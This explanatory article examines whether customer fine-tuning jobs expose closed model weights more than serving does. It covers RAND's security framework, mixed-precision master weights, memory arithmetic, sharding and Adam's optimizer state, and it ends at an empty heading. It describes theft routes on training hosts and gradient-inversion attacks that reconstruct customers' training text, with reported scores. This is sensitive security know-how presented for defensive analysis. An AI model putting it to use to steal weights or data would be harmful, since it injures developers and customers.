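# Full-precision weights, gradients and optimizer state in customer fine-tuning jobs

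## What a customer fine-tuning job is, and the case that it exposes weights

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the model predicts text, and software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning repeats this process for a much shorter time on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. An insurer might fine-tune a general model on its past claims letters so that the model writes new letters in the same form without pages of instructions. In a customer fine-tuning job, the customer supplies the examples, and a provider, either a cloud company or the model's developer, runs the training on machines it controls.

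Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, while others keep their weights closed and sell access to their models over the internet. In a fine-tuning job on closed weights, the provider trains the model at a customer's request but must never let the customer obtain the weights. Such jobs arguably expose closed weights more than ordinary use of the model does, because of what the machines running them hold and who else uses those machines.

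A model's ordinary use is serving, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Both serving and training run on accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. A node is one server with several accelerators, often eight, and a training host is a node running a training job. A tenant is one of several customers whose work runs on a provider's machines.

### One job, from upload to finished model

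Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to its Foundry platform, describes a typical job. The customer writes a text file with one example per line, each a short conversation that includes the reply the model should learn. The file must be smaller than 512 MB and contain at least ten examples, though Microsoft recommends starting with 50 good ones and regards hundreds or thousands as best practice. The customer uploads the file, and the service checks its format. The customer then picks a base model and a training method. The model can learn by imitating the example replies, from pairs of better and worse replies, or from scores that a grader assigns.

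The customer also chooses where the job runs. On the standard tier, training stays in the customer's region. On the cheaper global tier, Microsoft copies the data and the weights to whichever region has capacity. A third tier uses idle machines, and Microsoft may interrupt a job and resume it later.

Training proceeds in steps, each on a small batch of examples, and a step has four parts. In the forward pass the accelerators run the batch through the model, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss then measures the error. For text it is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token: a *p* of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.11, a *p* of 0.1 a loss of about 2.30. The backward pass works from the loss back through the model's layers and computes a gradient, which records for each trained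 parameter how the loss changes when that parameter changes. Last comes the update. In its simplest form it is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*,

where *g* is the gradient and *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the move. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.498. Most real jobs use a more elaborate rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, and these averages take up memory of their own. Serving needs the forward pass and none of the rest.

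If a Microsoft customer leaves the batch size on automatic, the service sets it to 0.2% of the number of examples. A file of 1,000 examples is therefore split into batches of two, and one pass through the file, called an epoch, takes 500 steps. At the end of each epoch the service saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which the customer can deploy or use as the starting point for another job. The three most recent checkpoints remain available when the job ends. The job takes minutes to hours. The customer then deploys the resulting model and pays for hosting by the hour. If the deployment receives no requests for 15 days, Microsoft removes it but keeps the model.

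In such a job, Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the base weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter.

### What customers could buy in late 2026

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products due for retirement, OpenAI closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it extended the restriction to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models, which for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano happens on 23 October 2026. No entry up to 20 July 2026, the date of the latest one, changes the fine-tuning timetable.

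OpenAI addressed that notice to developers on its own platform. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models separately, and in May 2026 its guide still listed seven of them: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller variants, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5 in a private preview. The guide also listed four open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. By then, Amazon had also opened fine-tuning of its Nova models to customers, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab offered fine-tuning through a training service named Tinker.

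The newest closed model in Microsoft's list, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has told customers of its own interface to move from that version to GPT-5.6 Sol before 11 December 2026. A thief who took base weights from one of these jobs would get a model that its developer is already replacing. Those weights are still secret and cost a great deal to make, but they are worth less to a thief than the weights of the developer's best model.

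### Three secrets on one machine

A fine-tuning host can hold secrets that belong to different parties. The base weights, the parameters the customer starts from, are the developer's secret if they are closed. The fine-tuned weights belong commercially to the customer, who paid for them and may have built a product on them. The training data also belongs to the customer and is often the most sensitive of the three, since it may contain medical notes, contracts or private correspondence.

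When a customer fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on Foundry, all three secrets are present, and the machines belong to a further party, Microsoft. Meta has already published Llama's base weights, so when a customer fine-tunes Llama, only the customer has anything to lose. This distinction matters for weighing evidence, because a thief who reconstructs training text from stolen gradients harms the customer but leaves the developer's weights as safe as before. Two of the secrets do overlap in full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight. It produces a complete model, so anyone who steals the customer's result has in practice also stolen the capabilities of the developer's model. An adapter on its own reveals much less.

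The claim that fine-tuning exposes weights is about theft, which also differs from tampering. A thief needs only read access to copy the weights. Tampering requires write access, for instance to add examples to the training file that make the finished model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. A flaw in a shared machine may grant either kind of access without the other.

### RAND's framework, and its treatment of fine-tuning

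Most discussion of weight theft uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report covers theft but not tampering, such as the poisoning of training data. It concentrates on weights because training a model costs far more than running one. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model once someone has the weights.

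RAND interviewed 32 experts and searched for real cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND scored how feasible each vector is for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then defined five security levels, one per class of attacker, and assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the matching attack becomes feasible. Level 3, for example, is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

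RAND lists five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment over an interface, and deployment on another organisation's premises. It puts customer fine-tuning under public deployment, along with serving, and the developer's own fine-tuning under research. Its benchmarks are organised by security level, with no separate list for machines that run customers' training jobs.

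Several individual measures do bear on such a machine:

- At level 3, weights may not sit on devices shared with other organisations, a practice that RAND calls common among cloud providers.
- Also at level 3, RAND suggests splitting fine-tuning into one interface for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, open only to trusted researchers. It warns that an engineer who can run a model with any loss function and read the result can easily extract the weights.
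- At level 4, RAND asks for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted while in use. The approved program decrypts the weights, runs inference and returns only the model's response. A training program has to save new parameters as well, and that description makes no provision for it.
- At level 5, one option is a sealed hardware module that can serve and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights.

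Together, these measures imply that RAND thought fine-tuning should be confined behind a narrow interface. They are not an assessment of whether a fine-tuning host is more dangerous than a serving host.

RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also has no list of requirements for a fine-tuning host, because the team chose not to set requirements for each environment. The report applies the same method to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It keeps the five classes of attacker, which range from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to about 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new and specific to know-how, such as coaxing secrets out of a researcher in conversation. It also defines five further security levels that build on the levels for weights. The report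 counts fine-tuning among the techniques a company may want to protect. Theft of these techniques is a possible addition to the three losses above, because a training host also runs the developer's training code.

### The argument in four premises, and its rival

The case that fine-tuning exposes weights more than serving does rests on four premises.

1. **A training host holds more weight material than a serving host.** A serving node needs one copy of the weights, often in a compact format. A training job may also keep a more precise copy, together with gradients and running averages for every parameter it trains.
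2. **The extra material is worth stealing.** It must give a thief something that the compact copy would not, such as a better model, an easier start for further training, or information about the data.
3. **The job writes this material out in bulk.** Checkpoints go to storage, and weights travel between machines and sometimes between regions, so that large files of weights exist in more places and large transfers look normal.
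4. **Other customers share the machines, and the boundary between them can fail.** An attacker could then rent a place beside the target and have no need to break in from outside.

The amount of extra material on a training host matters only if that material is useful to a thief. It may not be. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. Bulk writing and shared machines would each create an opening for theft even if a training host held exactly what a serving host holds.

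Writing weights out in bulk could matter because it conflicts with limits on outbound data. As an example of a level 3 defence, RAND describes a server that lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to leave. A job that regularly saves complete weights to outside storage cannot work under such a limit, so the provider must either move the storage inside the protected area or drop the limit. A job that saves only a small adapter puts far less strain on the limit.

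The opposing view is that serving exposes weights more than fine-tuning does, because it runs on more machines for longer. A fine-tuning job lasts minutes or hours, while a popular model answers requests around the clock from many nodes, each with its own copy of the weights. OpenAI will also keep running customers' fine-tuned models after it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs, and from then on its self-serve customers will add to the exposure only through serving.

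The two views can both be right, because the four premises concern the risk per hour on one node, while the rival view concerns the total risk over all nodes and hours. If a provider served a model from 1,000 nodes around the clock and kept ten busy with fine-tuning (invented figures), an hour on a fine-tuning node would have to be 100 times as risky as an hour on a serving node for fine-tuning to contribute as much to the total. But a single theft is enough to lose the weights for good, so an attacker has reason to look for the weakest node, whatever the average risk.

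## Master weights and the memory a training job needs

A serving host only computes with the weights, but a training host also updates them, often by amounts too small for the number format it computes in. Most training jobs therefore keep two copies of the weights at different levels of precision. The more precise copy is the first extra item that a thief might find on a training host.

### Why updates need a finer copy

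Accelerators usually run language models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of magnitudes but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next bf16 number above 1.0 is about 1.0078. If an update adds 0.001 to a weight of 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0 and the update is lost. The weight stays at 1.0 even after a thousand such updates. In the ordinary 32-bit format (fp32), the spacing near 1.0 is about 0.00000012, so the first update gives 1.001 and a thousand of them give 2.0.

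Most weights are much smaller than 1, and the spacing between bf16 values shrinks with the weight, so whether an update takes effect depends on its size relative to the weight. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives the threshold. Rounding erases every update to a bf16 weight *w* that is smaller than |*w*|/512, and some updates of up to |*w*|/256. An update of 0.00001, the size of a low fine-tuning learning rate, cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004. In SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, 88% of the weights in the part that users normally train are larger than that.

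Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping two copies of the weights. The forward and backward passes use a 16-bit working copy. The optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, applies each update to a 32-bit copy called the master weights. After each step, the software rounds the master weights to 16 bits to make the next working copy. Small updates accumulate in the master weights until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

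Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how slowly this happens. They trained five language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the parameters received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the values in the working copy did not change.

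Singh fine-tuned two robot models, SmolVLA and the larger π0.5, with and without master weights, and compared the stored weights before and after every hundredth update. Without the 32-bit copy, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights did not change the stored value. With it, at most 0.2% of SmolVLA's weights stayed the same. π0.5 succeeded on 97.7% of its test tasks with master weights and 89.0% without them. At a tenth of the learning rate, the success rates were 80.9% and 5.1%, though the short schedule left both versions undertrained. This is a single-author preprint on two robot models with two or three runs per setting, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, although the rounding rule does because it is arithmetic.

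### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The usual account of training memory comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited memory. It assumes full-parameter fine-tuning or training from scratch with Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps two running averages, or moments, for each parameter. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes and a 32-bit number takes 4, so each parameter needs:

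- 2 bytes for the working copy
- 2 bytes for the gradient
- 4 bytes for the master weight
- 8 bytes for the two moments

Training takes a total of 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for serving in 16 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB to train and 16 GB to serve, and one with 70 billion needs 1,120 GB and 140 GB. A node of eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB, so training the larger model takes at least two nodes. Two accelerators have just enough memory to hold its weights for serving.

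In practice the total is often higher. *Memory Requirements*, in the manual for DeepSpeed, the open-source training library that grew out of the ZeRO work, gives the total as 18 bytes per parameter, because the software converts the gradients to 32 bits for the update. Training must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on batches of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Recomputing most of the activations when needed cuts that to about 8 GB. Activations come from the customer's examples, so they matter more for the theft of training data than of weights.

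The first premise, that a training host holds more weight material, is weaker than the eightfold difference in memory suggests. Only 6 of the 16 bytes per parameter are weights, and they store the same value at two precisions. The other 10 are gradients and optimizer moments. Memory use also falls sharply when a job trains only an adapter, as Microsoft's customer jobs do, because the frozen base weights then need no master copy, gradients or moments.

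### Splitting the state across accelerators

Data parallelism is the simplest way to train on many accelerators. Each accelerator keeps a complete copy of the training state and processes its own share of the batch, and then the accelerators average their gradients. The duplicate copies waste memory. Sharding removes them by giving each accelerator only part of the state. ZeRO shards the state in three stages, which Rajbhandari and colleagues illustrate with a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 accelerators. Without sharding, each accelerator would need 120 GB.

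1. The first stage splits the master weights and moments. Each accelerator keeps 4 bytes per parameter in full and a 64th of the other 12, which comes to 31.4 GB.
2. The second stage also splits the gradients. Only the 2 bytes of the working copy remain in full, and the total falls to 16.6 GB.
3. The third stage splits the working copy too. Each accelerator keeps a 64th of everything, or 1.9 GB.

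A thief who can read one accelerator's memory can copy the complete model in the first two stages, because every accelerator holds the full working copy, 15 GB in this example. In the third stage, a single snapshot of that memory contains only part of the model. But an accelerator still needs a layer's weights to compute that layer, so during the forward pass each accelerator sends the part it stores to all the others just before they need it, and they discard it after use. The backward pass repeats this in reverse order, so every accelerator receives the whole working copy twice in each step.

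Each accelerator holds only a small part of the 16-bit model at any one time. DeepSpeed's manual gives the example of a model with 2.85 billion parameters whose largest layer has 32 million; holding that layer and its gradients takes about 0.12 GB. A snapshot of one accelerator's memory would capture its own fragment of the model and perhaps a layer or two. A program that ran there for one complete step could copy every layer as it was loaded and assemble the full 16-bit model. It could not assemble the 32-bit master weights in this way, because each accelerator updates its own part of them in place and DeepSpeed sends only the 16-bit values between accelerators. To get the complete 32-bit copy, a thief would have to read every accelerator's memory or find a place where the job has written the copy out.

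Two other ways of dividing the work keep the weights where they are. In tensor parallelism, which Rajbhandari and colleagues call model parallelism, each accelerator holds a slice of every layer, computes with it and exchanges the results with the others. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its output to the accelerator with the next run. Both methods send activations and their gradients between accelerators but not weights, so an observer on one accelerator sees only that accelerator's share of the weights, however long the job runs.

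How much splitting protects the model depends on how its parts are divided among nodes. Tensor parallelism needs very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two nodes, they got less than 5% of the hardware's peak speed. Providers therefore have good reason to keep all the slices of a layer inside one node, where an attacker who controls the node can read them all. Pipeline parallelism tolerates slower links, so the layers can sit on different nodes, and an attacker who controls one node then gets only part of the model. For a job small enough to run on a single node, splitting gives no protection against an attacker who controls the whole machine.

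### Offloading to ordinary memory and disk

Accelerator memory is scarce and expensive, so DeepSpeed can move parts of the training state into the server's ordinary memory or onto fast local disks (NVMe drives). Its manual estimates the memory needed for the 2.85-billion-parameter model on one node with eight accelerators. If everything stays on the accelerators under third-stage sharding, each needs about 6.1 GB. If the working copy, master weights, gradients and moments all move to ordinary memory, each accelerator needs only 0.12 GB for the current layer, and the server needs about 72 GB, including a 50% safety margin.

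Offloading moves the parts that sharding had split across the eight accelerators into one server's memory, where the operating system can read them. An attacker with full control of that system could copy the master weights without accessing an accelerator. Data offloaded to local disk remains there after the job ends, and even after a power cut, so the provider has to erase or encrypt it before another tenant uses the machine.

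### How current practice changes the account

Since 2019 developers have reduced nearly every entry in the sixteen-byte account, but many still keep the master weights in 32 bits.

Some jobs use no 32-bit numbers. DeepSpeed's source code includes one option for 16-bit master weights and gradients and another for 16-bit moments, both off by default. PyTorch's *Enhancing multimodal training and memory efficiency with DeepSpeed* reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter model in which turning on both options cut peak memory from 31.38 to 18.93 GB. The memory allocated to the job fell from 25.74 to 16.17 GB, close to the ratio of 16 to 10 expected if all entries take 16 bits and the master weights remain a separate copy. After 1,000 steps the loss was 3.12, compared with 3.09 with 32-bit master weights.

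According to PyTorch, many jobs converge well without 32-bit states. Singh's results are a reason for caution, because the loss may not show how much worse a model does at its tasks. In the SmolVLA runs at the default learning rate, the final losses were 0.29 or 0.30 without a full set of master weights and 0.26 with it, but task success differed by 10 to 14 points. In a rerun with more frequent re-planning, one of those gaps shrank to about 4 points. Singh also read the training code of 12 open robot-model projects and found that nine have a default or documented recipe that stores trained weights in bf16 with no higher-precision copy.

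Developers of large language models have been more willing to reduce the precision of the arithmetic than of the stored weights. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes training that uses an 8-bit format for the heaviest computation but keeps master weights, main gradients and optimizer state in 32 bits. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at the chip maker AMD round the weights to 4 bits for each computation, while the optimizer updates full-precision master weights. They only simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, so they could test its effect on quality but saved no memory.

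Research on dropping the 32-bit copy continues. *ECO* (2026) proposes an optimizer that compensates for rounding errors and needs no master weights. It singles out mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many blocks of weights for each token but must keep the master weights of all blocks in memory. *M+Adam* (2026), which also proposes a new optimizer, reports that training still converges less well or less stably with reduced-precision master weights than with 32-bit ones.

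The moments have proved easier to shrink. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) compares Adam's moments in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Muon, an optimizer that several recent large models use for most of their weight matrices, keeps one running average instead of two, which saves 4 bytes per parameter with 32-bit storage. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites Adam's memory use as a reason for using a similar one-average method on a newly added group of parameters. In tests on a small GPT-2 model, *MuonQ* (2026) stored Muon's average in 8 bits instead of 32, which cut its size from 324 to 81 MB with little loss of quality. Plain 4-bit storage reduced quality much more.

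Muon also changes how jobs shard. Adam treats each parameter separately, so software can split a matrix anywhere, but Muon needs the gradient of a whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a trainer that therefore assigns complete matrices to each accelerator, with at most five per accelerator outside the expert blocks. A fragment stolen from such a job would contain whole matrices but only part of the model.

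The table applies the same arithmetic to each set-up. It leaves out activations and the small scale factors that 4-bit formats need.

| Set-up | Bytes per parameter | Of which weights | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving in 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 GB | 35 GB |
| Serving in 16 bits | 2 | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Adam, mixed precision | 16 | 6 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
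| Adam, mixed precision, 32-bit gradients | 18 | 6 | 144 GB | 1,260 GB |
| Muon, mixed precision | 12 | 6 | 96 GB | 840 GB |
| Adam, all in 16 bits, separate master weights | 10 | 4 | 80 GB | 700 GB |
| Adam, all in 16 bits, one copy of the weights | 8 | 2 | 64 GB | 560 GB |

In the last row, the training host holds no more weight data than a 16-bit serving host, and a 70-billion-parameter job needs less than the 640 GB of memory in a single node, not counting activations.

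### What a thief gains from the extra precision

The second premise requires that master weights be worth stealing, which depends on where their extra digits come from. A bf16 number is the first half of a 32-bit number, so widening it adds 16 zeros at the end. DeepSpeed's code creates the master weights this way, copying the 16-bit weights into 32-bit variables when it sets up the optimizer. At that moment both copies hold the same information. Only this job's updates then change the lower digits, so those digits reflect the customer's fine-tuning and reveal nothing about the developer's base weights beyond what the working copy already reveals. This would be different if a provider loaded the base weights in 32 bits, for instance because the developer had handed over the master weights from its own training run.

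A thief also doesn't need the master weights to run the fine-tuned model. The forward pass during training uses the working copy, so that is the model the job has been testing. Miahi and Belilovsky rely on this in their system, which sends only the changed bf16 values to the machines that generate text. Those machines use the values to reconstruct the trainer's working copy bit for bit.

Rounding to 16 bits does destroy valuable information in one case, the fine-tuning of ternary models. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) studied these models in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*. Their weights take only the values −1, 0 and +1, multiplied by a shared scale. Fine-tuning keeps a higher-precision number for each weight, and the weight changes value when that number crosses a threshold. At low learning rates, most of the numbers that cross end up only just past the threshold, and rounding them to bf16 can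 push them back, undoing the change.

The team fine-tuned one such model, Falcon-E-1B-Base, on school mathematics problems. It gave correct answers in the required format 58.79% of the time. After the developer's documented export procedure, which passes the weights through bf16, this fell to 0.78%. Much of the drop was due to formatting. When the team scored only the last number in each answer, accuracy fell from 58.79% to 47.07%. At the much higher learning rate that the developer recommends, the export made no detectable difference.

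The remedy in that study matters more to a thief than the failure, because it shows that a thief who copies the trained codes needs no 32-bit numbers to run the model. When the codes were saved directly instead of going through bf16, accuracy stayed within the 4-point margin the team had set in advance. The fine-tuning therefore survived in fewer than 2 bits per weight, provided they were the bits the model had computed with. The bf16 export kept the base model's abilities but lost the effect of fine-tuning, which is the customer's secret.

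The premise is stronger for models that developers serve in 4 bits, because the gap between the serving copy and the training copy is much wider. Recent training methods support RAND's assumption that thieves will settle for 4 bits. DeepSeek trains the expert blocks of DeepSeek-V4 to tolerate 4-bit rounding and then generates text with the 4-bit weights. In the AMD experiment, a 20-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit arithmetic reached a validation loss of 3.3350, against 3.3283 for the same model in bf16, and needed about 5% more steps to reach the benchmark's target. Both teams applied the rounding during training, so a thief who rounds a model trained without it should expect a larger loss.

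In DeepSeek's method, even the working copy holds the expert weights at no more than 4-bit precision. The software rounds the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits, then losslessly converts the result to 8 bits because its existing training code computes in 8 bits. On such a host, only the master weights are more precise than the weights on a serving host. If a provider fine-tuned such a model for customers starting from the developer's unrounded weights, a thief could take more precise weights from the training host than from any serving host.

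That finer copy would be most useful for further training, such as adapting a stolen model to a new purpose or removing its safeguards. For a thief who already has a 16-bit copy, the gain looks negligible. DeepSpeed lets users rebuild master weights from 16-bit copies when they reload a job, though they lose some precision. Singh's π0.5 runs show that this can work well. Both versions began from the same weights, most of them rounded to bf16, and the version with master weights first converted these back to 32 bits. It reached 97.7%, so starting from the original 32-bit weights could have added at most 2.3 points.

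Starting from 4-bit weights is harder than starting from bf16. Rounding to bf16 changes a weight by at most about 0.4%. In the 4-bit format that DeepSeek and AMD use, the largest values are 3, 4 and 6, so a weight of 5 must be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%. A thief could convert the 4-bit weights to a higher-precision format and continue training, and the optimizer would probably correct some of the error. The AMD result supports this only indirectly, because those runs started from scratch rather than from a rounded copy of a finished model. The developers of ternary models publish a bf16 version for fine-tuning alongside the deployed ternary weights, which suggests that they consider the ternary weights alone a poor starting point.

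Master weights are also less attractive to steal because they are larger. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they take up 280 GB, compared with 140 GB for the working copy and 35 GB for a 4-bit copy. A thief who has to smuggle data out slowly would want the smallest version that works. Only someone who wants to resume the interrupted job exactly where it stopped needs the 32-bit values, and they would need the optimizer moments too.

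## Gradients and optimizer moments: what they reveal

Gradients and optimizer moments take up 10 of the 16 bytes per parameter in full-parameter fine-tuning with Adam. The second premise, that the extra material is worth stealing, therefore depends largely on what a thief could learn from them.

### How Adam turns gradients into updates

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, replaced the simple update, learning rate times gradient, with one that takes account of each parameter's past gradients. The first moment, *m*, averages the gradients, and the second moment, *v*, averages their squares. At each step Adam computes:

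*m*(new) = *β*₁ × *m*(old) + (1 − *β*₁) × *g*

*v*(new) = *β*₂ × *v*(old) + (1 − *β*₂) × *g*²

*m̂* = *m*(new) / (1 − *β*₁ᵗ) and *v̂* = *v*(new) / (1 − *β*₂ᵗ)

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *m̂* / (√*v̂* + *ε*)

Here *w* is the weight, *g* its current gradient, *η* the learning rate and *t* the step number. The constants *β*₁ and *β*₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, control how quickly the influence of old gradients decreases. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects this. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero.

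Suppose a weight starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.001, and the first two gradients are 0.2 and 0.1:

| Step | *g* | *m* | *v* | *m̂* | √*v̂* | *w* after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.00004996 | 0.1474 | 0.1581 | 0.49807 |

In step 1 the ratio of *m̂* to √*v̂* is 1, so the weight moves by the full learning rate. A gradient of 0.002 would have moved it as far. In step 2 the ratio is 0.93, so the weight moves by 0.00093. If a parameter's gradients keep changing sign, *m* stays near zero while *v* does not, so the steps become small.

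After 10 steps, a gradient counts for about 35% as much in *m* as a new one. In *v*, a gradient takes about 1,000 steps to fade that much. So *m* roughly averages the last 10 steps and *v* the last 1,000. The Microsoft job described earlier used 1,000 examples in batches of two, so at the end of the first epoch *m* mostly reflects the last 20 examples, while *v* covers the whole file.

### Why moments do not give away the weights

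The equations for *m* and *v* contain gradients but no weights. If the weight in the example had started at 3.0 and received the same two gradients, its moments would be identical, so a thief who has only the moments cannot tell the two cases apart.

The backward pass computes gradients from the weights and the data. But a gradient only gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the published attacks on gradients described below all start from known weights and solve for the text.

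Optimizer moments show how the weights moved. A thief who knows the learning rate can compute the latest update from one snapshot of *m*, *v* and *t*. With a snapshot from every step, they could add up the updates to get the full difference between the fine-tuned and base models. Adding this difference to the base weights gives the customer's finished model, which the thief can do if the base weights are published, as Llama's are, but not if they are closed and the thief doesn't have them. In both cases it would be easier to copy the fine-tuned weights, which are on the same host.

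The same numbers reveal something about the training method. The shapes of the arrays give the number and size of the layers, and the list of parameters that have moments shows which parts of the model the job trained. The ratio of *m̂* to √*v̂*, which Kingma and Ba call a signal-to-noise ratio, typically approaches zero near an optimum, so it also indicates whether training had converged. Most of this information is easier to read in the training code and settings on the host.

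### What moments add to stolen weights

Adam carries the weights, the two moments and the step count from one step to the next. A thief who has all of these, along with the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data and the state of any random-number generators, can continue the run exactly as the provider would have.

A thief who doesn't have the moments has to restart them at zero. The first update then moves every parameter that has a non-zero gradient by the full learning rate, as in step 1 above. Late in a run, when the original updates have become much smaller, an update this large can disturb the model. The usual precaution is to start with a very low learning rate and raise it as the moments accumulate.

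Resuming a customer's job exactly is worth little to a thief, because the job is short and produces a model fitted to one customer's examples. A thief training the stolen model on other data needs moments that reflect those data, and Adam builds these up as it runs. Moments would be worth more to someone who stole a developer's own training run with months of work still to do.

### Reconstructing text from gradients

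Gradients pose a greater risk to the customer's data than to the developer's weights. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the gradients they produced. Research on it comes mainly from federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each computes gradients on its own records and sends only the gradients to a central server.

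*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) traces the attack to a 2019 paper by Zhu, Liu and Han, which showed that such a server could reconstruct private data. Early attacks mostly targeted images. The attacker made up an input, computed its gradient and kept adjusting the input until its gradient matched the real one. Text is harder because nobody can adjust a word slightly. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes an early attack on text, LAMP, which alternated gradual adjustment with random search and used a second language model as a guide.

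*DAGER* (2024) presented the first method that recovers whole batches of text exactly. It relies on algebra. Inside the model, each token is a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden dimension (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). Let the rows of a matrix *Z* be the vectors of all *T* tokens in the batch. When a layer multiplies *Z* by a weight matrix *W* to produce *Q*, the gradient of the loss *L* for *W* is

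∂*L*/∂*W* = *Z*ᵀ × ∂*L*/∂*Q*.

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. With two tokens and *d* = 3, for example, all the columns lie in the plane that contains the two token vectors, and the vector of a token that was not in the batch would almost never lie in that plane. The attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors lie in the space the columns span. They then build sentences one token at a time, checking each partial sentence against the gradient of the next layer. The test works as long as *T* is smaller than *d*. Otherwise, the columns can span the whole space, and every token passes.

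*DAGER* reports ROUGE-1 scores between 98.2 and 99.7 on three datasets for Llama 2 7B with batches of 128 short sentences. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words or tokens the reconstruction shares with the original, and a perfect score is 100. Each batch took more than two hours. On GPT-2, whose hidden dimension is 768, the attack scored between 0 and 30.3 on batches of the same size. Larger models can therefore leak more text per batch. The attack also worked on the gradients of a large low-rank adapter for Llama 2, scoring about 94 to 95.

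Two attacks from 2026 address weaknesses in this method. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) deals with rounding, which pushes token vectors slightly off the plane and can make the yes-or-no test fail. The attack moves a candidate vector gradually towards the right subspace in the first 15 layers, then picks the nearest token. In tests on Gemma 3 4B with batches of four, storing the gradients in bf16 lowered its score only from 99.1 to 94.5. When Kalikman and colleagues ran the 2024 attack, DAGER, on the same bf16 gradients, it recovered nothing. *DAGER* had reported scores above 99 for Llama models in 16-bit precision, so the failure may depend on the model or on where the rounding happens.

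The main tests used sequences of only 16 tokens, far shorter than most fine-tuning examples. Adding random noise to the gradients, a common defence, lowered the score to 71.1 for a single sequence and 19.4 for a batch of eight, at a noise level that hardly affected fine-tuning accuracy.

Li and Li focus on longer texts. Their attack narrows the vocabulary, composes candidate sentences with a language model, and selects the few whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. They tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. They report that it still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128. The main results and the appendix give different measures for some of the same film review scores, so the table uses only their ROUGE-1 scores.

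| Attack | Model | Batch size | Text | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | Llama 2 7B | 128 | short sentences | 98.2–99.7 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 16 tokens | 98.8 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 16 tokens | 92.2 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 4 | reviews, up to 512 tokens | 94.4 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 8 | reviews, up to 512 tokens | 88.4 |
| 2024 attack, rerun by Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 8 | reviews, up to 512 tokens | 69.3 |

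### Whether a thief on the host needs gradients

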